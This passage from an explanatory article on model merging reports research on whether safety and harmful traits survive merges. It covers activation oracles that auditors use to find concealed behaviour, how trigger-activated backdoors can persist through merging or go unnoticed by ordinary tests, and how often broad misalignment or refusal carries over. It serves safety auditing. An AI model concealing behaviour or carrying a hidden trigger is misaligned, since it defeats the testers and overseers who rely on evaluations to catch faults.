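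Some protective abilities may be impossible to produce by merging. Zhou and Rodolà tested activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about another model's internal features. Auditors can use them to look for behaviour that the other model conceals. An oracle trained on two tasks together found a secret word 23.7 per cent of the time, without being trained to do so. Oracles trained on either task alone found it at most 9.5 per cent of the time, and the best merge of the two found it 12.6 per cent of the time.

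Between 63 and 70 per cent of the jointly trained oracle's weight change, measured by squared size, lay in directions that no weighted sum of the two parents can reach. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added this missing part to the closest weighted sum, the ability returned in proportion to the amount added. The missing part did nothing on its own. Joint training had therefore produced something that neither parent could pass on, so there were no separate advantages to combine through the Fisher–Muller effect.

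### Hidden triggers

A planted behaviour stays inactive until its trigger appears in the input. Merging with clean models should dilute it like any other change that only one parent has, but a strongly trained response can survive several merges. In the yes-or-no example, an answer would survive four equal merges instead of two if training had added 20 points to it instead of 5.

Merging does not dilute a planted behaviour if every parent model has it. This may be the case when all the parents are fine-tunes of the same compromised base model. A developer who merges several models from one family as a safeguard could therefore be combining copies of the same fault.

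Ordinary testing is also less reliable for triggered behaviour than for other traits, because the behaviour may not appear in a million tests if none contains the trigger. A clean result after merging is then poor evidence that the merge has removed the behaviour.

### Whether harmful traits have an advantage

The phrase "one bad model spoils the bunch" suggests that harmful traits are dominant, meaning that a merged model inherits them more readily than protective ones. A rough way to compare the experiments is to calculate how much of a parent's gain over the base model remains after a merge that weights the parents equally.

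| Trait | Other parent | Gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned adapter | 95 |
| Broad misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | Benign adapter of equal size | 1 |
| Refusing jailbreaks, Gemma-3-1B | Grader, with much smaller changes | 88 |
| Refusing jailbreaks, Gemma-3-1B | Grader, trained on as much data | 62 |
| Grading harmful prompts, Gemma-3-1B | Refuser, with much larger changes | 16 |
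| Following instructions, Gemma-3-12B | Its own base model | 49 |
| ToxiGen score, Gemma-3-12B | Its own base model | 0 |

The table contains no evidence that harmful traits are dominant in general. The figures vary very widely, and harmful and protective traits both appear near the top and near the bottom of the range. Refusal survived a merge with a model that hardly ever refused, and broad misalignment almost vanished in a merge with a benign adapter. Small differences between the figures mean little because they come from different models and tests.

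In these results, whether a merged model inherits a trait depends most on whether both parents have it. This usually favours safety in ordinary merging, because most fine-tunes of a safety-trained model will have kept some of its refusals, while serious misalignment should be rare. The safe merges of Llama 2 fine-tunes fit this pattern. The advantage would disappear if many developers had deliberately trained refusals out of the models being merged, because compliance with harmful requests would then be the common trait.

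A rare harmful trait can still pass into the merged model if its parent's weight changes are much larger than the others', or if the developer gives that parent a large share. This may be how one bad parent makes a merged model harmful, though the comparison between the grader and the refuser shows that the same mechanism can favour refusal. Functional conflict between a parent that refuses a request and one that complies could also affect the result, but none of these studies separated its effect from those of share and size.

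The developer's choice of tests may matter more than how the weights are combined. A search that scores merges only on helpfulness can discard cautious ones, and it does not penalize harmful behaviour that no test question elicits. A developer who wants to screen a merge therefore needs to test it with harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and questions from the subjects on which each parent was trained, because the model can keep a narrow fault in one of those subjects while behaving normally elsewhere.
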